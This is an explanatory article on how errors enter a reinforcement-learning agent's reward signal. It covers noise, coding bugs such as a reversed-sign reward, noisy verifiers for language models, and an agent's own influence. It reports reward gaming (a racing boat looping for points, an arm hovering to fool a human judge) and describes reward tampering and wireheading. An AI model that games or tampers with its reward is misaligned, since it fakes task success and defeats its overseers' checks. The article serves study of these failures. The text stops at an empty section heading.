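# Sources of error in an AI agent's reward signal: noise, coding bugs and the agent's own influence

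## What is a reward signal, and where can errors enter it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, using numerical scores for its attempts. The learning program is the agent, and everything outside it is its environment. If the program controls a robot, the robot's motors and sensors usually count as part of the environment. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then enters a new state, and the agent receives a single number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The learning algorithm typically makes an action more likely in a given state if it brought more reward than the agent had predicted, and less likely if it brought less.

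The agent's objective is the largest total of reward over time, which may mean passing up the largest reward on the next step. A common formula for the total is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives third adds 8.1 to the total. Because later rewards count, an agent will go through several steps that pay nothing in order to reach one that pays well. This is just as true when the large reward is a mistake: every step on the way to it gains in value.

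In supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, each training example comes with its correct answer. A reinforcement learner gets only a reward, so the reward has to express everything the designers want. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The agent also has to try an action to find out what reward it brings. It explores, sometimes for millions of steps, and reaches situations the designers never imagined, so it can easily run into a mistake that no human tester would find.

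### From a mopped floor to a number in memory

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates several kinds of accident with a fictional robot that cleans an office. Suppose its designers decide to give the robot one point for every mess it removes. They still need a way to detect when it has removed one. So a camera photographs the floor every second, and a program finds the messes in each picture and gives one point for every mess that was in the previous picture but isn't in the current one.

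The robot mops up a coffee stain (the event). The camera takes a new picture of the floor (the sensor reading), which shows three stains instead of the previous four. The reward code compares the two pictures and returns 1. The computer stores the 1 in memory, and the learning algorithm reads it from there and makes mopping a little more likely.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call this whole chain the reward process. They describe it as typically including an implemented reward function (the code that turns information about the situation into a number) and a mechanism that collects sensor data for that function. It may also include a way for the user to update the function. In some reward processes, a human judge gives the score, or a model trained on human judgements predicts the score a person would give. For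 a language model that solves mathematics problems, the reward often comes from a verifier, a program or model that checks the answer and returns pass or fail. A reward process is occasionally called a "reward machine", but that term also refers to a separate formalism that represents a reward function as a finite set of states with transitions between them.

Every link in the cleaning robot's chain can fail, each for different reasons. The table gives hypothetical examples.

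| Link | Random noise | Coding fault | The robot's own action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A passer-by happens to wipe up a stain and the robot gets the point | None: no code has run yet | The robot spills coffee and mops it up |
| Sensor reading | Flickering light hides a stain for one picture | The camera software sends an old picture again | The robot drops a cloth over a stain, or blocks the lens |
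| Reward code | A faint smudge counts as a stain in one picture and not in the next | A loop skips one edge of the picture | The robot edits the program |
| Stored number | An electrical disturbance changes one digit | The number outgrows its place in memory and turns into a different number | The robot overwrites the number |
| Delivery to the learner | A message gets lost on the way | The algorithm reads the reward for the previous step | The robot feeds a number of its own into the line |

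The spill, the hidden stain and the blinded camera all come from Amodei and colleagues. The lower entries in the last column sound more exotic because they require a robot that can reach its own computer. The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning excludes them, because it counts the reward calculation as part of the environment, even when that calculation runs inside the robot's own body, and assumes that the agent cannot alter it at will. Amodei and colleagues objected that this is not literally true, because even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, has to exist somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with a wide enough range of actions could in principle tamper with it.

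### True reward and observed reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defines terms that cover all of these failures. The true reward is the one the designers would give if they judged the situation correctly. The observed reward is the number the learner receives. Any difference between them is reward corruption, whatever its cause. When the robot drops a cloth over a stain, it receives an observed reward of 1 and does not see that the true reward is 0.

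How much harm an error does depends first on whether it repeats. Noise is random error that varies each time the process gives a reward, while systematic error recurs whenever the same situation or behaviour does. Suppose glare from the wet floor randomly hides one in five cleaned stains from the program, and flickering light gives an idle robot a point in one second out of ten. A single point is then poor evidence of which action is better, but after a few hundred tries the averages settle near 0.8 for mopping and 0.1 for standing still. Both averages are slightly off, but mopping is still clearly the better action.

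The cloth, however, gives a reward of 1 every time, so its average is 1 and the agent learns to choose it over mopping. More experience makes this worse, because every trial repeats the same error and increases the agent's confidence in its estimate. Everitt and colleagues observed in the 2017 paper that most reinforcement learning methods allow for a noisy reward. Corruption is the harder problem because the observed reward may be a biased estimate of the true one, so even its long-run average can be wrong.

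In all the opening examples of the same paper, the observed reward is high where the true reward is small or zero. The paper therefore rejects the assumption that the two rewards never differ by more than some small amount, which might have limited the problem.

### The four opening examples

The 2017 paper lists these four examples together without indicating which of them happened. It cites an experiment only for the boat race.

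*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes OpenAI's own experiment with the boat-racing game CoastRunners, run using Universe, its software for training and measuring agents. Most people would say that the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than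 anyone could reach by completing the course in the normal way.

In one hypothetical example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, or triggers a buffer overflow (a fault in which data spill past the end of their place in memory and overwrite what is next to them), and that it then observes the maximum reward. This example combines several causes of error. The sensor fails physically, the code may fail too, and neither failure affects the reward until the robot steps into the water. The error is not noise, because the shower gives the maximum reward on every visit, so a robot that maximises observed reward stays there.

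Wireheading is when an intelligent agent takes over its reward channel and gives itself the maximum reward directly. Everitt and colleagues name no machine that had done this, but the later paper on tampering describes a precedent in animals. In 1954 Olds and Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains and gave the rats a button that switched on the current. The rats pressed it compulsively and forgot to eat and sleep. Because the experimenters had built the button, the result is evidence of what a learner does when such a device is available, but much weaker evidence that a learner would make one. In the 2021 revision of the tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues judged that the reinforcement learning agents of the day mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, but that judgement predates today's language-model agents.

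In the last example, also hypothetical, the error comes from misreading a person's behavior rather than from a faulty sensor or program. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent receives no score. It watches a supervisor who knows the true reward function and infers what the supervisor values from their actions. If the supervisor takes the left corridor instead of the right one, the agent infers that whatever lies to the left is worth at least as much as whatever lies to the right. The agent in the example systematically misreads one of the supervisor's actions as a wish to stay in a certain state, and concludes that this state is far more desirable than it is. Similarly, a robot might see a person stop in a doorway every morning to look for her keys and conclude that she likes doorways. The supervisor's behavior can also mislead the agent, because people do not always act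 in their own interest. An agent that assumes they do will draw the wrong conclusion from a bad habit.

### A badly chosen rule or a badly executed one

In the boat race, every target the boat hit added the points that the game's makers intended, so a programmer checking the code line by line would have found nothing to correct. The error was in choosing that score as a measure of racing.

Suppose instead that OpenAI had sensibly rewarded the boat for its finishing place, but a bug had recorded "first" whenever the boat left the track. The agent would have learned to leave the track. As in the real case, the boat would collect reward without racing, but the repair would be different. Someone could fix the bug by correcting a line of code and keep the rule, whereas the real case, in which the code had no such bug, requires rethinking what to reward.

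Accounts of the boat's reward rule differ. A 2020 post by DeepMind researchers describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. In OpenAI's account, nothing was added and the points are simply the game's score. OpenAI ran the experiment, so its account deserves more weight. In both accounts, the error is in the rule, and the program implemented it correctly.

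Other cases are much harder to sort. The DeepMind post describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead exploited a simulator bug by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. This looks like a coding fault, but the post attributes it to the task specification, because the designers had tacitly assumed that the simulated physics was sound when they set the task. According to the post, the same thing can happen outside a simulator, for instance if someone sets a traffic-routing system its task on the assumption that the road network's software has no security holes.

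A toy-brick task in the same post is hard to classify for another reason. The designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one, and as a step towards this they rewarded the agent when the bottom face of the red block was more than 3 centimetres up. The agent flipped the block over. Either the designers chose a poor rule (height of the bottom face), or they had a good rule in mind (lift the block) and wrote it down wrongly, and the program alone doesn't show which. Replying to a reader, one of the authors suggested treating whether the reward captures the idea of the task as a matter of design, and mistaken assumptions about the environment, along with tampering, as matters of implementation. This is a reasonable way to divide the work among engineers. It is less help in classifying a failure afterwards, because it requires a statement of what the designers meant that is separate from their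 code, and often there is none. Even for the boat race, Everitt and colleagues could say only that the true reward might depend on the boat's final position or on its time, according to what the designers intended.

A trial-and-error learner responds to how much reward an action brings, whether or not that reward comes from an error, so finding the cause is left to the people who have to fix it. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an agent that discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function. To the agent, the overflow is part of how the environment works, not a bug, and using it is as valid as any other strategy.

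### Gaming and tampering

Another distinction is between what the agent does to the world and what it does to the reward process. Terminology varies. Anthropic uses "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the letter of a model's training but not necessarily its spirit. "Reward hacking" is the broadest and loosest term. Laidlaw (2025) opened a talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, with the boat race and remarked that "you kind of know it when you see it", before proposing a stricter definition.

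*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) identifies two sources of reward hacking. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a reward function that wrongly gives high reward to some undesired behaviour, without changing the function. The boat did this, and so does a cleaning robot that spills coffee to mop it up. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. It may tamper with the human feedback that trains the reward function, the observation the function uses, the code, or the register that stores the reward. Blocking the camera's lens tampers with the observation. Overwriting the stored reward is an extreme form of tampering called wireheading.

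Tampering does not require a motive. The designers of a reward function expect it to match their intentions under certain conditions. Under the test that Everitt and colleagues use, an agent tampers with the function if it influences it by making some of those conditions fail. If one extends this test to sensors, the shower robot tampers with its reward even if it only stepped under the water and found that the reward increased.

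The cloth over the stain is a borderline case. The camera works correctly and shows a cloth, so one could say the robot is gaming a rule that counts visible stains. One could equally say it is tampering with the input, because it changed the information the reward code receives about the floor. The DeepMind post describes a real experiment with the same ambiguity. An agent was supposed to grasp an object while a person judged its attempts on camera, but it learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the person.

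When gaming and tampering can be told apart, the distinction indicates what kind of fix is needed. A more accurate reward function would in principle fix gaming, although *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* treats whether anyone can achieve that accuracy in practice as one of the largest open questions. Accuracy may not help against tampering, because an agent that can bypass or replace the reward function can do so even if the function is perfect. Tampering calls for something closer to computer security, with sound software and hardware around the reward function and protection for the feedback that trains it.

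## When does random noise in the reward mislead a learner?

Random noise is usually the mildest kind of reward error, because a learner that tries an action often enough can average it away. Suppose the true reward for mopping up a stain is 0.5, and flickering light adds an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation (roughly, its typical size) of 0.2. The robot might receive 0.71 for one stain and 0.38 for the next. In the average of many rewards, positive and negative errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average of n rewards is

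σ/√n

where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of a single reward. The average is typically off by 0.1 after 4 stains, by 0.02 after 100 and by 0.002 after 10,000.

Because the typical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tries, the robot needs many more tries to measure a small difference reliably. Suppose it is comparing two actions and wants the difference between their true rewards to be twice the typical error in its measurement of that difference. It needs 32 tries of each action if the true rewards are 0.1 apart, and 3,200 if they are 0.01 apart.

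Noise also makes learning less stable, because most algorithms adjust their estimates after every reward or small batch. A common rule moves the estimate a fraction α (alpha) of the way towards each new reward. With α = 0.1, the robot's estimate keeps fluctuating around the true value with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Setting α to 0.01 reduces this to about 0.014, but the robot takes ten times as long to respond when the true reward changes.

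### Picking the highest of many noisy estimates

Averaging gives an unbiased estimate of each action's value, but a learner usually wants the best action, and the highest estimate tends to be too high because it is likely to have a positive error. If ten actions all have a true value of 0.5 and each estimate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest estimate averages about 0.81. With a hundred actions, it averages about 1.0.

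The mistake is harmless in this example because all ten actions are equally good. But suppose there were an eleventh action, and the learner knew its true value was exactly 0.6. This action would be the best choice, but more than 97 percent of the time at least one of the ten inferior actions would have an estimate above 0.6, and the learner would choose that one instead.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis. A decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. They recommend pulling each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, with a stronger pull for noisier estimates. If the true values of actions typically vary as much as the noise does, an estimate should move halfway back to the average, so 0.81 becomes about 0.66.

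The same bias occurs inside Q-learning, a widely used algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Its target for an action is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The highest of several noisy value estimates tends to be an overestimate. Q-learning uses this maximum in its targets, so they are too high on average even if the noise in the rewards averages zero, and the error carries over into the targets for earlier states. *Double Q-learning* (Hado van Hasselt, 2010) demonstrated this with a simulated roulette table, where the learner could place any of 170 bets or leave. A one-dollar bet loses about five cents on average, but after 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning with a step size that shrinks with experience still valued every bet at more than 20 dollars. Van Hasselt's solution was to keep two sets of estimates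 based on different experience, using one to choose the best action and the other to value it. An action overestimated by chance in the first set is no more likely than any other to be overestimated in the second. The method can undervalue actions, but in the roulette test it approached the right values much faster.

### Heavy-tailed errors in a learned reward model

Repeating an action corrects an overestimate of its reward only if the error is new each time. A learned reward model, which predicts the score a person would give, makes the same error every time it scores the same answer. These errors may look random across answers, but training searches a very large number of answers for the highest score, so it can favor answers whose scores are too high. Whether this misleads the learner depends on how common very large errors are.

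An error distribution is light-tailed if large errors become rare at least exponentially fast, as they do in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly. Suppose the true reward of answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. An answer that scores 10 has an expected true reward of 5, because such a score most likely comes from a true reward and an error that are both large. Now suppose the error is heavy-tailed, with a 1/x² chance of exceeding x, for any x of at least 1. An answer that scores 10 then has an expected true reward of about 0.3, and one that scores 100 has about 0.03, so selecting the higher-scoring answer lowers the expected true reward. This happens because one error in a hundred exceeds 10, whereas a true reward of 10 almost never occurs, so the error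 accounts for nearly all of the score.

Developers usually restrain this search with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the penalty may fail if the error is heavy-tailed. In the example, one answer in a trillion has an error of at least a million. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least 1,000. Its KL divergence is only about 0.02, and its true reward has barely changed. With normally distributed errors, raising the average error by just 1 would require a divergence of at least 0.5.

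Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the best policy's true reward rises without limit as the penalty is loosened. They also tested existing reward models and found the results consistent with light-tailed error. Heavy tails are therefore a possible danger for future reward models rather than a known defect of the ones they tested. Light tails do not guarantee safety either, because a real reward model's errors may depend on the quality of the answer.

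### A verifier that is sometimes wrong

A pass/fail reward has no tails at all, since it can only be 0 or 1. It can still be wrong in two ways. Let a be the false-positive rate, the chance that the verifier passes a wrong answer, and b the false-negative rate, the chance that it fails a correct one. If a model answers correctly with probability p, correct answers contribute p(1−b) to its average reward and wrong answers contribute (1−p)a. The expected observed reward is the sum of these:

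a + (1−a−b)p

This is a straight line in p. If a + b is below 1, the line slopes upwards, so a policy that is right more often still earns more reward. The table compares a policy that is right 30 percent of the time with one that is right 60 percent of the time.

| a | b | 1−a−b | Average reward at p = 0.3 | Average reward at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
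| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

In the second row the better policy still earns more reward on average, but the gap has narrowed from 0.30 to 0.21, so detecting it takes about twice as many tries. In the third row the verifier's verdicts are random, so both policies earn the same reward on average. In the last row the worse policy earns more.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) develops this model into a theory of training in which 1−a−b determines whether a language model improves, drifts or collapses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, reports that experiments on code generation support the prediction. However, the kind of error also mattered somewhat. With 1−a−b held at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with a clean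 reward.

If the two rates are known, the equation can be turned round to give a corrected reward:

(r−a)/(1−a−b)

where r is the verifier's 0 or 1. For a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a pass becomes 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a fail becomes −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. A correct answer passes 80 percent of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A wrong answer passes 10 percent of the time and averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. Both averages are now right, but the distance between a pass and a fail has grown from 1 to 1.43, and the noise has grown with it. If a + b were 0.9, the distance would be 10.

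*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this correction and a second one that needs only b. The second method multiplies each update by b after a pass and by b−1 after a fail. With the same error rates, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. Over many tries they average 0 for a correct answer and −0.7 for a wrong one, so the method makes wrong answers less likely without directly reinforcing or penalizing correct ones. It never divides by a small number, so it is steadier when the verifier is poor.

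GRPO, the training method used in these experiments, complicates both corrections. It samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction removes any constant and the division removes any scale factor, so a reward corrected beforehand would produce exactly the same update as an uncorrected one. Cai and colleagues apply their corrections after this step. Their corrected and uncorrected runs therefore also differ in how they normalise rewards, which may account for some of the difference in results.

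Cai and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks. With artificial errors at a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, both corrections brought the Qwen and Llama models close to the results of training on clean rewards, measured by whether at least one of eight attempts was right. To test real errors, they used a rule-based checker, which often rejects correct answers in an unexpected format, and estimated b by having a small language model re-examine a random sample of the rejected answers. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 25.2 percent of questions correctly before training, 41.1 percent after training with the plain checker and 43.1 percent with the second correction. When the small language model graded the answers directly, accuracy reached only 29.6 percent.

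Error rates help explain that last figure. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. By the formula, the rule-based checker preserves about 90 percent of the difference in reward between good and bad policies, and the language-model verifier preserves about half.

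### When one kind of wrong answer passes more often

The formula treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose wrong answers that contain a certain phrase pass 90 percent of the time, other wrong answers pass 2 percent of the time, and at first only 1 percent of wrong answers contain the phrase. The overall false-positive rate is less than 3 percent. With a false-negative rate of 20 percent, a + b is about 0.23, which looks safe. Yet a model that always gave a wrong answer with the phrase would earn 0.9 on average, more than the 0.8 it would earn by answering every question correctly.

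A weaker model has even more to gain from such a loophole. With a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and a 30 percent chance of being right, an honest attempt gets an average reward of 0.31, so any kind of wrong answer that passes 35 percent of the time gets a higher one. Training can reinforce that kind of answer only if the model sometimes produces it.

In a controlled study described by Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues planted faults of this kind in a verifier for arithmetic problems. When the verifier passed any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6 percent to 0.6 percent. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. A third trigger worked only half the time, and the model did not learn to use it, which makes sense because a model with an accuracy near 85 percent earns more by solving the problem than by using the trigger. Across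 the experiments, the damage depended on how much extra reward a trigger brought and how often the model initially used it.

A verifier can systematically reward bad outputs even if nobody planted the flaw. A test suite may have errors, for example, or a language model may approve empty answers. In one study in the survey, a language-model judge tended to accept generic opening phrases, and training continued until 94 percent of the trained model's outputs were "Thought Process:". Because this error is systematic, further training only reinforces the behavior it rewards.

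### How much noise can language-model training tolerate?

Published studies differ widely on when random noise misleads a learner. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives an optimistic answer. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of its experiments, reversing the rewards for up to 15 percent of whole groups of answers kept the best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run, while reversing 10 percent of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. When Lv and colleagues reversed the reward on 40 percent of questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent without noise.

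Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, came to the opposite conclusion. They sampled 20 supposedly wrong answers from a dataset that Shao and colleagues had used to show that a model can learn from entirely wrong answer keys, and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key; in other cases the checker had failed to match an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem, checked the supposedly wrong answers against that list, and inspected samples by hand. They discarded 16.4 percent of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. Training on these problems gave 9.0 percent lower accuracy on MATH-500 than training on clean data, and did no better than training with a reward only for putting the answer in the right format.

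Much of the conflict comes from calling very different errors "noise". When Lv and colleagues reversed 40 percent of the rewards, both error rates became 0.4, so 1−a−b was 0.2. The formula predicts slow learning in the right direction at 40 percent and no learning at 50 percent, which is what they found. By contrast, the wrong answer keys in Zhu and Kang's data came from a model of the same type as the one in training. Such a key rewards a mistake the model already tends to make, every time the question comes up. They found that the model's average reward was 149 percent higher on the wrong keys than on clean data, which suggests that it was collecting reward for its existing errors.

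The same difference explains why Zhu and Kang got no benefit from Cai and colleagues' second correction when they tested it with half of the labels wrong. The correction assumes that the error rates are the same for every question. Both corrections still worked in one test where Cai and colleagues set the false-negative rate at 5 percent for some formats and 45 percent for others, with a false-positive rate of 20 percent. But a + b stayed below 1 for every format, so a correct answer was always more likely to pass than a wrong one. On a question with a wrong key, the correct answer always fails and one particular wrong answer always passes. An average error rate does not identify these questions.

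Zhu and Kang argue that their kind of error is more realistic, because most verifiers in practice are fixed rules that give the same answer the same verdict every time. They also tested human errors. They took a random sample of 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. This is good evidence that human labelling errors do harm, although the dataset is an extreme case, with 62 percent of the sampled labels wrong.

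Tolerance also depends on the model and the subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested seven combinations, and in most of them corrupting up to 30 percent of the labels made little difference. Qwen models tolerated up to 70 percent in mathematics and science, but on graph problems their performance dropped at 50 percent, as did that of Llama models. A tolerance of 70 percent is consistent with the formula because a wrong answer key, unlike a reversed reward, still fails most wrong answers, so a can stay low while b rises. Llama fitted corrupted labels almost as quickly as clean ones, which the paper interprets as memorisation. In the experiments of Lv and colleagues, a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30 percent of the rewards, although the formula predicts slower learning at that rate. So when a + b is below 1, the reward still favours correct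 answers on average, but a particular model may not learn from it.

### Training on random rewards

Surprisingly, some models reportedly improve even when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. A coin flip passes right and wrong answers equally often, so 1−a−b is zero and the reward contains no information about which answers are right. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes contradictory findings about such rewards. One group reported large gains on MATH-500 for Qwen models trained on random rewards. Another attributed the gains to the training procedure and the way performance was measured, and found that random rewards do not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes damage it.

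Any improvement has to come from the model or the training procedure. Shao and colleagues suggested that training brings out reasoning patterns the model had already acquired in pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learned from large amounts of text. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests instead that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. The paper tested this with new arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but training became unstable with random or wrong ones.

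*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolated the influence of the model by training two versions of OLMo-2, saved at different points in pretraining, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The outcomes differed. Since both versions learned from the same answers, the difference cannot be explained by Chen and colleagues' earlier proposal that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model because more of its answers are correct. A gain from random rewards is therefore evidence about the model and should not be counted as evidence that training tolerates noise.

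Coin flips have a milder effect when they replace only a few rewards. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction*, trained a small transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to repeat ten symbols in reverse order. The reward was the fraction of symbols it got right before its first mistake. In one experiment, each attempt's reward had a one percent chance of being replaced by a fair coin flip. This hardly changes the average reward and doesn't change how policies rank, so the difficulty comes from the occasional misleading update.

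Osband's method gives more weight to surprising successes and less to surprising failures. It multiplies how much better or worse an action did than expected by how improbable the action was, then converts the product into a weight between 0 and 1. For an action that the policy takes one time in a hundred, a reward 0.5 above expectation gets a weight of about 0.91, and a reward 0.5 below gets about 0.09. At a coin-flip rate of one percent, the method reached a substantially lower error than three established methods. But the established methods did badly at every rate tested, so their poor results probably had more to do with how little they learned in 1,000 training steps than with the noise.

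The method is also vulnerable to the selection problem described earlier, because a bad action with a lucky reward looks the same as a surprising success. Osband warns that performance collapses once the noise in a rare, inferior action's reward is about as large as the gap between that action and the best one. Ordinary training gets worse gradually as the noise grows.

### Noise in a reward rule with memory

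In all the cases so far, a random error affects one reward at a time. In a finite-state reward machine, whose states record progress through a task, one error can affect everything that follows. For example, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. The reward machine moves to its second state when a sensor detects that the robot is at a coffee machine, and gives a reward of 1 when the robot then reaches the office. If the sensor wrongly detects a coffee machine, the reward machine moves to the second state and stays there, and the robot goes to the office without coffee.

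Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, measured how noise affected agents in two simulated worlds. They trained the agents without noise until the agents always succeeded, then randomly altered some of the detected events. When they altered 30 percent of the events, the success rate fell to 61 percent in one world but only to 97 percent in the other. In the second world, the agent failed only by going to the wrong target. An error when it first saw its instructions gave it the wrong goal, so it would have failed even if every later reading had been correct.

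Even an accurate sensor can often be wrong when it reports a rare event. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office with 108 squares, two of which have coffee machines. The sensor is right 99 percent of the time, both on squares with coffee and on squares without it. If a robot stood once on every square, the sensor would on average report coffee correctly 1.98 times and falsely 1.06 times, because 106 squares have no coffee. A report of coffee is therefore correct only 65 percent of the time.

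Parac and colleagues designed a method that accounts for this. The agent assigns a probability to each state the machine could be in, instead of assuming one. After the first report of coffee, it would assign about 65 percent to having coffee and 35 percent to still needing it. The agent also learns the machine's rules from its own noisy records, and may leave an unlikely record unexplained if this keeps the rules simple. The method assumes that the agent always knows whether an attempt has ended and whether it succeeded, so noise affects only the record of progress.

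When 90 percent of the noisy sensor's reports were right, the method did about as well on three office tasks as an agent with a correct, hand-written machine. At 80 percent, it still solved the two easier tasks but did worse on the hardest, which required visiting four places in order. An earlier method that treats every report as correct did well without noise and much worse with it. In one test with several noisy sensors, the learned machine outperformed the hand-written one. In the hand-written machine, small probabilities that the task was already finished added up with every step and could end an attempt too early. The learned rules slowed this build-up.

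Longer tasks are harder because each added event is another chance for error. If each report is correct 80 percent of the time, three reports in a row are all correct about half the time, and five in a row about a third of the time. With sensors this accurate, the agents learned to visit up to three places in order. Performance began to decline at four places and dropped drastically at five, because the agents had too few error-free records of success to learn the rules from.

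## Which coding bugs have produced false rewards?

Most of the coding bugs behind documented false rewards are small. Programmers have reversed a sign, measured an object's height from the wrong point, and written a check that accepts a picture of an item in place of the item. Some bugs distort every reward from the first step of training, while others have no effect until the agent behaves in a way that triggers them. Agents often find such behavior through trial and error.

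### How trial and error finds a bug

Suppose the cleaning robot's reward code doesn't check for blank pictures, and the camera sends one whenever something jolts it. If the floor has 12 messes, a blank picture shows none of them, so the code gives the robot 12 points. Early in training, the robot moves more or less at random, and it eventually bumps into the desk that holds the camera.

Suppose the learning algorithm starts with an estimated value of 1 for mopping and 0 for bumping the desk, and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward. One bump raises the estimate for bumping to 1.2, which is higher than the estimate for mopping. The camera recovers, the messes reappear in the next picture, and the robot bumps the desk again. The estimate rises to 2.28, and after ten bumps it is about 7.8. The moves that bring the robot to the desk gain value too, so the accidental bump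 becomes a routine without the robot needing to know what a camera or a program is.

An agent is likely to trigger even a rare bug by accident because it takes so many steps. If a random step triggers a bug one time in a million, a human tester who tries a thousand steps has about a 0.1 percent chance of seeing it. An agent that takes ten million random steps will trigger it about ten times on average, and has less than one chance in 20,000 of missing it.

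A dormant bug of this kind passes every test that doesn't reproduce the behaviour that triggers it. A bug that distorts every reward should be easier to catch, because any test with a known correct reward can expose it. A dormant bug is easier to notice if it makes the reward too high, because the agent keeps repeating the behaviour that triggers it. If the reward is too low, the agent learns to avoid that behaviour and collects no more evidence about the bug. A robot that wrongly lost 12 points at the desk would avoid the desk, and its owners might never ask why. Bugs that make rewards too high are therefore probably over-represented among the known cases.

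### A reversed sign

The best-known bug that affected every reward comes from OpenAI's early work on training language models with human judgements, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). In one task, people read an excerpt from a book with four possible continuations and chose the most "positive and happy" one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and a language model then trained to write continuations that the reward model scored highly. To keep the text natural, the training also penalised KL divergence from the starting model. The intended reward was in essence

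r − β·KL

where r is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty.

A reorganisation of the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. According to the paper, this alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The paper does not print the faulty line, but the algebra can be reconstructed. Reversing the whole expression, r − β·KL, gives −r + β·KL, which rewards the model for moving away from natural language. If the sign in front of the penalty changes too, the result is −(r + β·KL), or −r − β·KL. The penalty then has its original sign and only the score is reversed, so training pushed the model towards the worst-rated text that was still fluent.

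Suppose the starting model is equally likely to produce two continuations, and the reward model scores them 1 and −1. With β = 0.5, the best policy under the intended formula produces the better continuation about 55 times as often as the worse one. Under the faulty formula, it produces the worse one about 55 times as often. The bug resembles a pass/fail verifier that fails every correct answer and passes every wrong one, so its verdicts carry as much information as a perfect verifier's.

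The instructions told human raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The developers were asleep during training, so they noticed the error, which affected every reward, only after training had finished. The paper suggests that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker stop the production line, could have prevented this by letting any rater halt the training.

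### A wrong reference point

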